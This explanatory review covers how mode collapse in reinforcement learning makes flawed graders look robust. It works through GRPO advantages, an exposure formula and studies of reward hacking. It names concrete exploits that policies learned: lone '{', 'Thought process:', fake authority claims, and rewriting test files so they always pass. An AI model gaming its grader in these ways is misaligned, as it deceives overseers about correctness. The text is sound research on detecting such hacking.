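# Policy diversity collapse and the apparent robustness of graders

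## Why few observed exploits do not show that a grader is sound

When a large language model is trained with reinforcement learning, it produces answers, an automatic grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If the grader approves wrong answers, training can teach the model to produce them, so developers watch for such answers during a run. Finding few of them does not show that the grader is sound, because the model may have stopped producing the kinds of wrong answer that the grader would approve. Training can concentrate a model's outputs on a few approaches, which researchers call diversity collapse or mode collapse, and this can make a badly flawed grader look reliable.

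### Policies, graders and exploits

The policy is the model being trained. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, some of which are so improbable that they never appear in practice. The grader is whatever assigns the reward, such as a reward model trained on human preferences, a second language model acting as a judge, a rubric with weighted criteria, or a set of tests for code. Papers on mathematics and programming usually call it a "verifier". An exploit is a wrong or unwanted output that the grader accepts or scores highly.

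Some exploits are very simple. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, mentions language-model judges that approve an answer consisting of only a colon. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the code tests despite being known to be wrong.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy learns to earn its reward through exploits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) identifies it by a rise in reward and a fall in correctness. The paper also notes that the set of exploits stays the same throughout training as long as nobody changes the grader. Training changes only how often the policy samples from that set.

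### How training reinforces what the grader accepts

Many of the experiments on this subject use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each step the policy writes a group of outputs, say eight, for the same prompt. The grader gives each output a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group and computes an advantage:

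Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (s + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of output i, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the grader accepts one output out of eight (reward 1) and rejects the other seven (reward 0), the accepted output gets an advantage of about 2.5 and the others get about −0.35 each. If it accepts six of the eight, each accepted output gets only 0.54. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

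GRPO's formula does not include correctness, so GRPO amplifies anything the grader accepts, as Gupta and Joshi note. A single exploit sampled alongside seven failed honest attempts gets the full advantage of 2.5. But the formula applies only to outputs that the policy wrote. If no output triggers a flaw in the grader, that flaw does not affect training or show up in the logs.

### What goes into an exploit rate

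The exploit rate of a run is the share of its outputs that are exploits. We can break it down by sorting the wrong outputs into strategy families, which are groups of outputs that share an approach to satisfying the grader, whatever their wording. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses 14 such families for judges of mathematics answers, including bare punctuation, empty openers such as "Thought process:", and unsupported claims that the answer is correct.

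Two numbers describe each family. Its propensity is the probability that the policy produces an output from it. Its false-positive rate is the share of its wrong outputs that the grader accepts. Lyu and colleagues call the product of the two the family's exposure, and use it to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. The exposures of all the families add up to the exploit rate:

exploit rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₖfₖ

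where p stands for propensity and f for false-positive rate. This is only the law of total probability. It is exact if the families do not overlap, contain nothing but wrong outputs, and between them include every wrong output, honest mistakes too.

Training is meant to change the policy's propensities, not the grader's false-positive rates. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

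| Family | False-positive rate | Propensity early in training | Propensity late in training | Exposure early | Exposure late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.00006 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.009 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| Total | | 0.08 | 0.0101 | 0.0235 | 0.00056 |

The exploit rate falls by a factor of about 42. At the batch size that Lyu and colleagues use, 256 outputs per step (32 prompts with eight outputs each), the count falls from about six exploits per step to 0.14, or one every seven steps. The grader has not changed, but anyone watching the count would think it had improved enormously. The late exploit rate would be 0.00056 whether the grader's false-positive rate on family B were 0, 0.9 or 1.

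Repairing the grader could have produced the same exploit rate of 0.00056, if the propensities had stayed the same and every false-positive rate had fallen by a factor of 42. The exploit rates in the two cases differ only when the outputs change again, for instance because a developer trains a different model against the same grader. If that model has the early propensities, the repaired grader still lets through 0.14 exploits per step, while the unrepaired one lets through six.

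Replacing the exploit rate with a single false-positive rate for the whole grader does not help much. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) distinguishes the exploit rate, which is a share of all sampled outputs, from the false-positive rate, which is a share of only the wrong ones. But in the example the overall false-positive rate also falls, from 29% to 5.5%, because nearly all the remaining wrong outputs come from family C, where the grader does well. The rate can also rise. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one.

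Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's acceptance rate for a particular string could differ from the average for its family by up to 67 percentage points. A policy that drifts from one wording to another within a family can therefore change that family's false-positive rate even if the grader stays the same. The families have to be fairly narrow for the formula to be useful.

A measured rate of zero deserves particular suspicion. Ray warns that it means zero only on the cases tested, and one of Ray's own results shows how little that can mean. The software tool jsonschema, which checks whether data follow a declared format, accepted none of 80 adversarial inputs, but it had been unable to parse any of them.

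### Four explanations of a quiet run

A run is quiet if its monitors detect few or no exploits. Its low exploit rate is apparent robustness, whatever the cause, and there are at least four possible causes.

The grader may be sound, meaning that its false-positive rate is close to zero in every family that a policy might use, including families that the present policy does not use. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the judge xVerify came close to this, at least for the patterns they tried. It accepted each of their 14 test strings on at most 0.4% of 471 problems, and exploitation never set in, even though the researchers had deliberately taught the policies to produce those strings.

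The policy may be solving the task honestly, in which case it rarely produces wrong outputs for the grader to accept. A grader that accepts wrong outputs would then give nearly the same scores as one that rejects them.

Few exploits may appear because training ran for too few steps or gave too little reward to the exploits that did occur. In a control run by Lyu and colleagues, an ordinary policy trained for 300 steps against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a judge that a policy had already exploited in another team's experiments. The judge accepts a lone opening brace on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. Yet only five of the policy's 76,800 outputs came from the 14 families, and no exploit took hold. When the researchers seeded the patterns into the policy before training, the same judge was exploitable in all three runs on hard problems. A much longer run with the ordinary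 policy might or might not have found the flaw. That policy's propensities to produce the patterns were so low that the lack of exploitation is almost no evidence about the judge.

Finally, the policy may have narrowed. It once produced, or could have produced, outputs that would have exposed a flaw, but training has since made them less likely. Lyu and colleagues saw this happen to one family of exploits. In one of their runs, the judge accepted unsupported explanations of correctness 90% of the time and false claims of authority 61% of the time. The policy settled on the claims of authority, and the explanations dropped out of its outputs even though the judge accepted them more often. Exploits were still common in this run, so it shows only how one serious flaw can disappear from view.

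*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner case, in which the researchers planted flaws in a grader for arithmetic problems so that it accepted any output containing a chosen three-token phrase. Some of these phrases were rare at the start and tended to appear with wrong answers. They became rarer during training and had no effect on it. The flaw remained throughout, and the researchers knew about it only because they had planted it. This differs from a general loss of variety, because the reward for correct answers pushed the phrase out.

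These explanations make the exploit rate a confounded measure, since a factor other than the grader's soundness could produce the same low rate. A developer wants to know the false-positive rates, but training changes the propensities, and the exploit count reflects only the products of the two. More than one explanation can hold at once, as when a policy always solves a problem by the same correct method and is therefore both honest and narrow. More detailed logs of the same run do not settle the matter, because Moya and colleagues prove that, in their setting, no one can tell from the training record alone whether accepted errors exist.

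One confirmed exploit proves that a grader is flawed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of newly credited rubric criteria that were incorrect rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so those graders were clearly unsound. The absence of such a rise would not show as firmly that a grader is sound.

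### Why ordinary monitoring misses the narrowing

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) argues that the usual training metrics do not reveal that a policy has narrowed. The title is Bajaj's term for a failure during which every measurement in use looks normal, and mode collapse is one of the examples. Reward improves, and each output scores well on its own because the policy has settled on outputs that score well. The outputs have lost their variety, but no measure that takes them one at a time can detect this, because a thousand copies of one good answer have the same average quality as a thousand different good answers.

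Like the reward curve, the exploit rate does not reveal diversity collapse, because a monitor checks each output for acceptance and correctness, then takes an average. A developer who relies on both therefore does not have an independent check. The remedy is to measure the outputs as a set. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a known but missing monitor would catch. Collapse looks like the second kind, because a diversity test would detect it but standard training loops do not include one.

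The argument is sound, but Bajaj offers no experiment on mode collapse to support it. The closest thing to data is a figure from Pandey's *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), where accuracy stayed at 0.86 to 0.88 over five periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. Bajaj presents this figure as empirical, but it comes from a simulation in which Pandey drew outputs from 20 categories, then eight, then three, and held accuracy steady by design. Pandey also describes a real recommendation system that grew repetitive for one to two weeks while its offline metrics stayed healthy, but gives no data for it. The simulation illustrates the possibility Bajaj describes but can't show how often it occurs.

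### When the grader learns from the same policy

Co-training makes this worse. In co-training, developers update the grader and the policy together or in alternation, so that the grader can learn to reject new exploits as they appear. But the grader learns from the policy's outputs. In *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the policy works through a batch of multi-step questions, a rubric model writes criteria for each step and scores it, and both models then update on that same batch. The rubric model cannot learn from a kind of failure that is absent from the batch.

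Before reinforcement learning, Tian and colleagues prepared their grader, a rubric model, using attempts from a weaker model, because a near-perfect model would have produced almost no faulty actions to learn from. Once reinforcement learning starts, the supply of faulty actions depends on what the policy still gets wrong.

If the grader in the table's example learns from each exploit it lets through, most repairs late in training will address family C, which the grader already handles best. Family C then supplies about one exploit every eight steps, or 89% of the total, while family A supplies about one every 65 steps and family B supplies none. The other two families' false-positive rates, 0.6 and 0.9, therefore barely change. Exploits are few and repairs are seldom needed, as would also be the case if the grader had become sound.

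Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the same ambiguity in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, where they examine groups of outputs that all receive the same reward, from which GRPO learns nothing. In a run that alternated between policy and rubric on a fixed schedule, such groups made up 27% to 32% of those tested through step 800 and 44% at step 1,000. Either the rubric could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones, or the answers had become too similar to distinguish, and the fixed schedule gave no way of knowing which. Only the first problem calls for a better rubric. Chen and colleagues study wasted training rather than exploits, so their figures don't show how often collapse hides a flaw. But they interpret the reward spread only alongside a measure of how varied the outputs are, and an exploit count needs to be read with that measure too.

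Replacing the policy with a dedicated attacker solves only part of the problem. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, have one language model attack a grader and another patch it, stopping after a few attacks in a row fail. They call the resulting grader "robust against the current hacker", a necessary qualification because a different attacker may still succeed. On one task, attackers that could not read the grader's code missed a flaw in every attempt, but attackers with access to the code found and used it.

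## Which grader flaws a policy finds

A grader can have many flaws, but a training run usually reveals only one or two of them. Lyu and colleagues asked whether a developer could predict which ones. Auditing the grader measures only what it accepts, so they also audited the policy. They predicted that the pattern with the highest exposure would take hold first.

### Predicting the first exploit

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and the task was mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Without intervention, this policy almost never produces the 14 patterns in the study, which made up 19 of 174,760 outputs. The researchers therefore made the patterns more likely through a short round of fine-tuning on 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers. They replaced some of these answers with fixed strings, one for each pattern, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought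 process:".

Each pattern appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers made three versions of the policy and rotated these doses between them in a Latin square, so that every pattern had each dose once. Because the doses were unrelated to how readily any judge accepted a pattern, the experiment could separate the effect of dose from the effect of judge acceptance.

Before training, the researchers measured each string's false-positive rate on 471 problems and estimated the propensities from 4,000 samples per policy on each set of problems. From these they calculated each pattern's exposure, stated here as the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with the judge as the only source of reward. A pattern counted as exploited once accepted wrong outputs of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points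 in two evaluations in a row.

There were 36 main runs. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, three seeded policies and two problem sets, one hard and one easy. Nine more used three other judges on hard problems, and three used a policy fine-tuned without any of the strings. Exploitation set in during 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs, the highest propensity in only two, and neither in five.

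The researchers also used AUROC to evaluate each measure across every pattern in every run. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the 24 core runs, AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone and 0.847 for propensity alone. It was 0.379 for the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, so expecting more exploitation where the judge was less accurate would have been worse than guessing.

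Exposure appears to predict only slightly better than the false-positive rate because most patterns are easy to rule out. A policy can't exploit a string that the judge almost never accepts, and the false-positive rate is enough to identify those strings. It is much worse at predicting which of several strings the policy will find first when the judge accepts them all.

In the main runs, the strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than would slip into real data by accident. Six further runs used only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that the pattern with the higher exposure had a lower value for one of the factors of exposure, which was the false-positive rate in four runs and propensity in the other two. The brackets below give propensity and then false-positive rate.

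| Higher-exposure pattern | Exposure | Other seeded pattern | Exposure | First takes hold at step | Other takes hold at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority (2.1%, 61%) | 3.33 | Unsupported explanation (0.6%, 90%) | 1.35 | 60 | never |
| Claim of authority (2.2%, 61%) | 3.37 | Unsupported explanation (0.4%, 90%) | 0.89 | 50 | 70 |
| "{" (2.5%, 69%) | 4.33 | "Thought process:" (0.7%, 86%) | 1.46 | 40 | 50 |
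| "{" (2.6%, 69%) | 4.55 | "Thought process:" (0.6%, 86%) | 1.24 | 40 | 170 |
| Unsupported explanation (1.4%, 90%) | 3.23 | Fake system message (1.9%, 30%) | 1.43 | 60 | never |
| Unsupported explanation (1.6%, 90%) | 3.66 | Fake system message (2.0%, 30%) | 1.55 | 50 | never |

The policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first every time. Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, it began at a step number of about 280 divided by the exposure, as it would if a pattern needed a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold. The actual number of rewards varied widely, from 234 to 804. In all six low-share runs, exploitation began earlier than the formula predicted, though within its margin of error.

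In four other runs, the researchers simulated a repair by repeating earlier runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still settled on the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had settled on before, and it settled on a different one 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run. A developer who patches exploits as they appear in the logs may gain little more than a similar delay.

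Egashira and colleagues provide independent support by planting flaws in an arithmetic grader. As Gupta and Joshi summarize the results, the damage to accuracy tracked how often a trigger initially appeared, multiplied by the average advantage it earned. When the grader accepted anything containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. When it accepted anything opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

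These results cover one policy of 1.5 billion parameters, one kind of mathematics, and 14 patterns that the researchers already knew about. A larger policy might find a pattern that is not on the list, and an exposure audit can rank only the patterns it tests.

### Quiet runs with different causes

The same experiments contain two kinds of quiet run, and their training curves would not tell them apart.

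| Judge | Policy | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Unseeded | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Seeded, hard problems | 3 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Unseeded | 0 of 1 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Seeded, hard problems | 3 of 3 |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | Seeded, hard problems | 0 of 3 |

The first two judges are badly flawed, and they looked fine only while the policy didn't exploit their flaws. In the unseeded run against R1-Distill-Verifier, the policy's five pattern outputs could have earned at most one reward every 60 steps on average. Against xVerify, a pattern that made up 5% of outputs could earn one about every 20 steps at an acceptance rate of 0.4%, the highest for any string. The run with R1-Distill-Verifier, the flawed judge, could therefore well show fewer of these rewards than the run with xVerify.

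The timing formula suggests that 300 steps without exploitation are weak evidence of a robust grader. The ordinary policy's exposure is below 0.03 even against a judge that accepts all 14 patterns. At that exposure, the formula predicts that exploitation would begin after about 10,000 steps, though nobody has checked whether it holds that far outside the data.

The result was the same with a bigger judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which accepts a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems and almost none of the other strings. Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that the policy that had seen "{" in only 0.3% of its fine-tuning examples would not learn to exploit this flaw.

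Other groups have seen similar quiet runs without trying to produce them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a policy a fixed bonus whenever its answer showed a chosen feature, such as praise of itself. They tried four features on two datasets. The bonus was available in all eight combinations, but in two of them the policy never learned to collect it. The researchers suspect that the features in those two cases, blessing phrases in one dataset and a particular layout in the other, were too rare for the policy to find by chance.

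EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testing environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The group had more trouble than expected getting reinforcement learning to produce any hacking at all. It suspects that the policy, a Qwen 3 model, is the cause, and plans to switch to the GPT-OSS family, in which fine-tuning more readily produces a general tendency to hack. This explanation is a guess, but the flaws were certainly present, because the researchers had put them there.

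Whether a policy finds a flaw also depends partly on luck. Gupta and Joshi cite ten training runs on mathematics that used the same judge but different random seeds. Five of them collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. A team that had done only one run would have had an even chance of concluding that the judge was safe.

### A judge that failed its tests and went unexploited

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported a result that was hard to explain before anyone measured exposure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with a two-stage grader, in which a language-model judge rechecked the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. For the judge, they compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an ordinary model, with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which they had made by fine-tuning the same model to check answers.

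Fine-tuning raised the judge's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that the rules had rejected. Yet the fine-tuned judge was the one the policy exploited. After about 450 training iterations, the judge's reward rose sharply while the reward from GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a reference, fell. Most of the exploits were single symbols such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish.

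This did not happen with the original judge, although it did badly when the researchers tested it directly. It accepted gibberish 20.8% of the time and empty symbols 23.6% of the time, compared with 10.6% and 29.5% for the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the original judge. That cannot fully explain the result, since the same starting policy easily exploited the fine-tuned judge.

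Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with their seeded policies, so that the propensities were the same for both judges. They also tested exact strings instead of averaging over a family. The original judge accepted "{" on 13% of problems, compared with 63% for the fine-tuned judge, and "Thought process:" on 37%, compared with 61%. On hard problems, one of the three seeded policies exploited the original judge, and it was the only one whose top exposure was above 1.92. No pattern in the main runs took hold at an exposure below 1.92.

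The original judge was therefore unsafe. It gave lower scores to the strings a policy was likely to try, but a policy that tended to try somewhat different ones could exploit it. The same thing probably happened in the earlier experiments, though nobody measured how often the larger policy used there produced each string before training, and its grader had the extra rule-based stage.

In the earlier study's run with the judge xVerify-3B-Ia, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout, and in direct tests the judge accepted none of six representative patterns more than 1.1% of the time. Both this run and the one with the original DeepSeek judge were uneventful, and only the direct tests showed that the DeepSeek judge had many flaws.

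### How small a seed is enough

Exploits get into training data by accident as well as through planted strings. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a coding environment around an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. The policy can edit both its solution file and the test file, so it can earn the reward honestly, rewrite the test so that it always passes, or change the puzzle to one it can solve.

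Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, cheated. o4-mini hadn't been asked to cheat, but sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. After this fine-tuning, cheating peaked at 80% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during reinforcement learning, but stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B.

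For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers also removed the cheating solutions from the data and repeated the training. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, even though the tests were as easy to rewrite as before, and the policy solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. This experiment is closer to ordinary practice than planting strings, because the exploit came from a real model's output and a routine data filter was enough to hide the flaw.

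The amount of contamination mattered, but its effect differed between models. The researchers contaminated 5%, 10% or 20% of 2,000 examples and compared the results in three small models. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of around 80% at every share, but got there sooner with larger shares. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at roughly half with the larger ones. Lyu and colleagues also saw more exploitation at higher doses, though this evidence is weaker than their main result. On the core judges, the 4.0% dose led to exploitation in seven cases of 112, the 1.2% dose in two and the 0.3% dose in none, a trend that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

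Fine-tuning also seems to affect which flaw a policy finds. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it rewrote the test almost every time, and changed the target number in at most 0.04% of cases. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without any fine-tuning, always changed the target and never touched the test file. The models also differ in size, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason. Either run alone would have revealed only one of the grader's two flaws.

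Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) has data on how rare an exploit can be and still take hold. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and got a hidden reward for using a particular word. The word always earned the reward, so only the model's propensity to use it varied.

| Rewarded word | Share of outputs before training | Steps until half of outputs contain it |
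|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect, a company that sells tools for training models, concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rarity only delays an exploit. The trend is clear enough, but the conclusion goes beyond the data. With 128 outputs per step, even "Tuesday" appeared about once every five steps. In the mathematics experiments, the 14 patterns combined were about 15 times rarer in the ordinary policy than "Tuesday". If an exploit is so rare that the policy might never sample it in a run of normal length, it makes no practical difference during that run whether the exploit is prevented or only delayed.

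### Why exploits took hold only on hard prompts

In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the ordinary policy had solved once or twice in eight tries, and never on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, seven showed exploitation only on the hard set, and none showed it only on the easy set. The judges were no stricter on easy problems, accepting 14.7% of the pattern outputs on both sets.

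The difference comes from GRPO's advantage. If a judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, the advantage of each accepted output works out as

A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of outputs on hard problems, which gave an accepted output an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one because fewer honest answers succeeded on hard problems.

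That is the value of an exploit when the judge accepts it. When the judge rejects it, the advantage is negative, and on easy problems a rejection costs more. Averaged over both outcomes, the advantage of a pattern with false-positive rate f is

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

so a pattern gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's outputs in general. Take a pattern with a false-positive rate of 50%. On hard problems, with q at 0.21, its average advantage is +0.71. On easy problems, with q at 0.64, it is −0.29, and training makes the exploit rarer. When the researchers weighted this quantity by propensity, the AUROC on the core runs rose from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly because the new score no longer raised false alarms about easy problems. Some patterns there had exposures of up to 9.4 and still went nowhere.

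The two sets of problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap. The formula also implies, though the researchers did not test this, that an exploit can fade during training with no change to the grader. As the policy improves, hard problems become easy for it, and an exploit that would have increased reward at the start can stop doing so.

Results from Prime Intellect seem at first to contradict this. Their model wrote short texts under a list of rules and earned a hidden reward for using the word "silver". Hacking was fastest, at 38 steps, when the visible task was practically impossible. It took 47 steps when the task was so easy that the model had full marks from the start, and 77 steps when the task was moderately difficult and the model could still improve.

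The reason is that in the mathematics experiments an exploit could at best equal an honest answer, since both earned 1, while the hidden word earned extra reward on top of the task score. Once every output had full marks for the task, only the word made their rewards differ, so GRPO amplified it. Easy prompts therefore protect a pass/fail grader, but not one that gives extra points for style, length or flattery, as rubrics and reward models may.

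Closing a loophole can backfire for the same reason. When the company banned words containing the letter "v", such as "silver", the task became harder to do well and the hidden word spread more readily.

Task difficulty can also directly raise a policy's propensity to try exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including claude-sonnet-4.6 and gemini-3.1-pro, in text-based games with known exploits. For most models and games, cheating rose steadily as the games got harder. The tests involved no training, so this effect is separate from the one in the formula. On hard tasks, a policy may both try more exploits and learn more from each success.

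### Why the initial rate did not predict the onset in SimHack

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that, even if exposure is informative, a policy that hacks more before training often does not succumb sooner. The paper draws on 325 training runs on programming problems, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and 33 training recipes. A recipe is the starting policy, the order of the prompts, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of outputs per prompt. In most runs, the loophole was a test function that the policy could write for itself.

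The onset of hacking here means the first training step at which half of all outputs were hacks. One policy with a higher initial rate of hacking reached onset later than another with a lower rate, and the same policy could reach it at very different steps under different training recipes. Onset came earlier when there were more outputs per prompt, and also when training started with the easy problems.

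Lyu and colleagues compared patterns that competed inside one run. The learning rate, the prompts and the number of outputs were the same for all of them, so these could not affect the ranking. Deng and colleagues instead compared whole recipes, which differ in those settings. Going from 16 to 64 outputs per prompt, for instance, quadruples the number of hacks per step if the initial hacking rate stays the same. The learning rate determines how far each reward moves the policy, and the order of the prompts determines when hacks face strong competition from honest answers.

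The two studies also measured different things. The hacking rate in SimHack includes attempts that fail to earn the reward, so it is closer to propensity than to exposure, and propensity alone was a poor guide in the mathematics experiments as well. One study defines onset as a rise of five percentage points, which shows that a policy has discovered an exploit, and the other as a share of one half, which shows that the exploit has taken over. Wang and colleagues found that discovery does not always lead quickly to takeover. In most of their runs the rewarded feature spread by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset, but a strict layout spread much more slowly, apparently because it was hard for the small policy to produce.

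Their runs also suggest why a starting rate can mislead even within one recipe. Some features tended to accompany good answers early in training, so ordinary learning made them more common. On medical questions, blessing phrases were not particularly linked to success and took hold at step 68. Self-praise was linked more to failure than to success, and did not take hold until after step 450 on either dataset. The pattern is tentative because there were only six runs, but it fits the formula above, which depends on how an output scores relative to the rest of its group.

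SimHack is a simulator that accounts for these interactions. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and it learns from a few real runs how the rewards in one step change those probabilities in the next, including on other prompts. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset for eight recipes on the larger model with an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave a larger error of 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies by chance. The researchers then used the simulator to choose new prompt orders, which delayed the onset in real training by 96.6% on average.

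That last result is encouraging for anyone who wants a longer useful run. It is also a reason for caution about runs that show no exploitation, because the loophole was the same under every order, and a run that stopped before the delayed onset would not have revealed it.

Exposure does not explain one finding in the study as easily. In a second environment, the policy could pass by satisfying only the examples shown in the prompt. Among outputs that did so, genuine but faulty attempts were fairly common at first, and programs that hard-coded the expected answers were much rarer. Yet the policy came to favor hard-coding, probably because it works on every problem. Each faulty program is wrong in a way specific to its problem, so rewarding one teaches the policy little about the next. Exposure is therefore useful for comparing patterns only if a policy can learn each of them as a habit.

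### Takeovers, and a worse flaw that never showed

Exposure predicts the first exploit but not later ones. In three of the four low-share runs where the judge accepted the rarer pattern more often, that pattern took over from the first exploit before the run ended, even though its initial exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46.

The average advantage explains this too. At the beginning, the judges accepted about a fifth of all outputs, so both patterns were well above average and the more frequent one accumulated reward faster. Once claims of authority filled most of a group, the group's acceptance rate approached their own rate of 61%, so they no longer had an advantage. Unsupported explanations had a false-positive rate of 90%, which gave them an average advantage of about 0.6 whenever the policy produced one. In all six runs in the study with a second exploit, the second exploit had a higher false-positive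 rate than the first.

But a takeover requires the policy to keep producing the better exploit, if only occasionally. The first two runs in the table of low-share runs used the same judge and seeding recipe but different random seeds. In the second run, explanations took hold 20 steps after claims of authority and had replaced them by the end. In the first, explanations had already vanished from the outputs, and claims of authority were not replaced, even though explanations had started with higher exposure there than in the second run (1.35 against 0.89).

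This is the only case in these experiments in which an exploit demonstrably disappeared during training while the judge would still have rewarded it. The other runs against flawed judges that had few exploits had few because the policy hardly ever produced them, even at the start. The exploit count is low in both cases, but logs from the first few dozen steps may still contain exploits that the policy lost during training. If the policy never produced the exploits, those early logs are no more informative than later ones.

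## How reinforcement learning narrows a policy

Reinforcement learning often discards strategies, whether or not they are exploits, just as it discarded the unsupported explanations. Making a rewarded output more likely leaves less probability for all other outputs, and a strategy that the policy rarely samples has few chances to be rewarded.

### Why entropy falls

Researchers usually follow this narrowing through policy entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over its options. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

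H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A policy's entropy is zero when the policy always chooses the same option and highest when all options are equally likely. For a language model, the options are normally tokens, the short pieces of text that the model writes one at a time, and the reported entropy is an average over all positions in the outputs.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models on mathematics and code without trying to preserve their entropy. In every run, entropy fell steeply at the start and kept falling toward zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, saw the same pattern in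 a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, where most of the drop came within 50 training steps.

The explanation starts with how a model assigns probabilities. It gives each option a score, called a logit, and the option's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Suppose a training step changes each logit by a small amount Δzᵢ. To a first approximation, the probabilities change by

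Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ (Δzᵢ − m)

where m is the average logit change, weighted by probability. An option therefore gains only if its logit rises by more than the average. Substituting this into the formula for entropy gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

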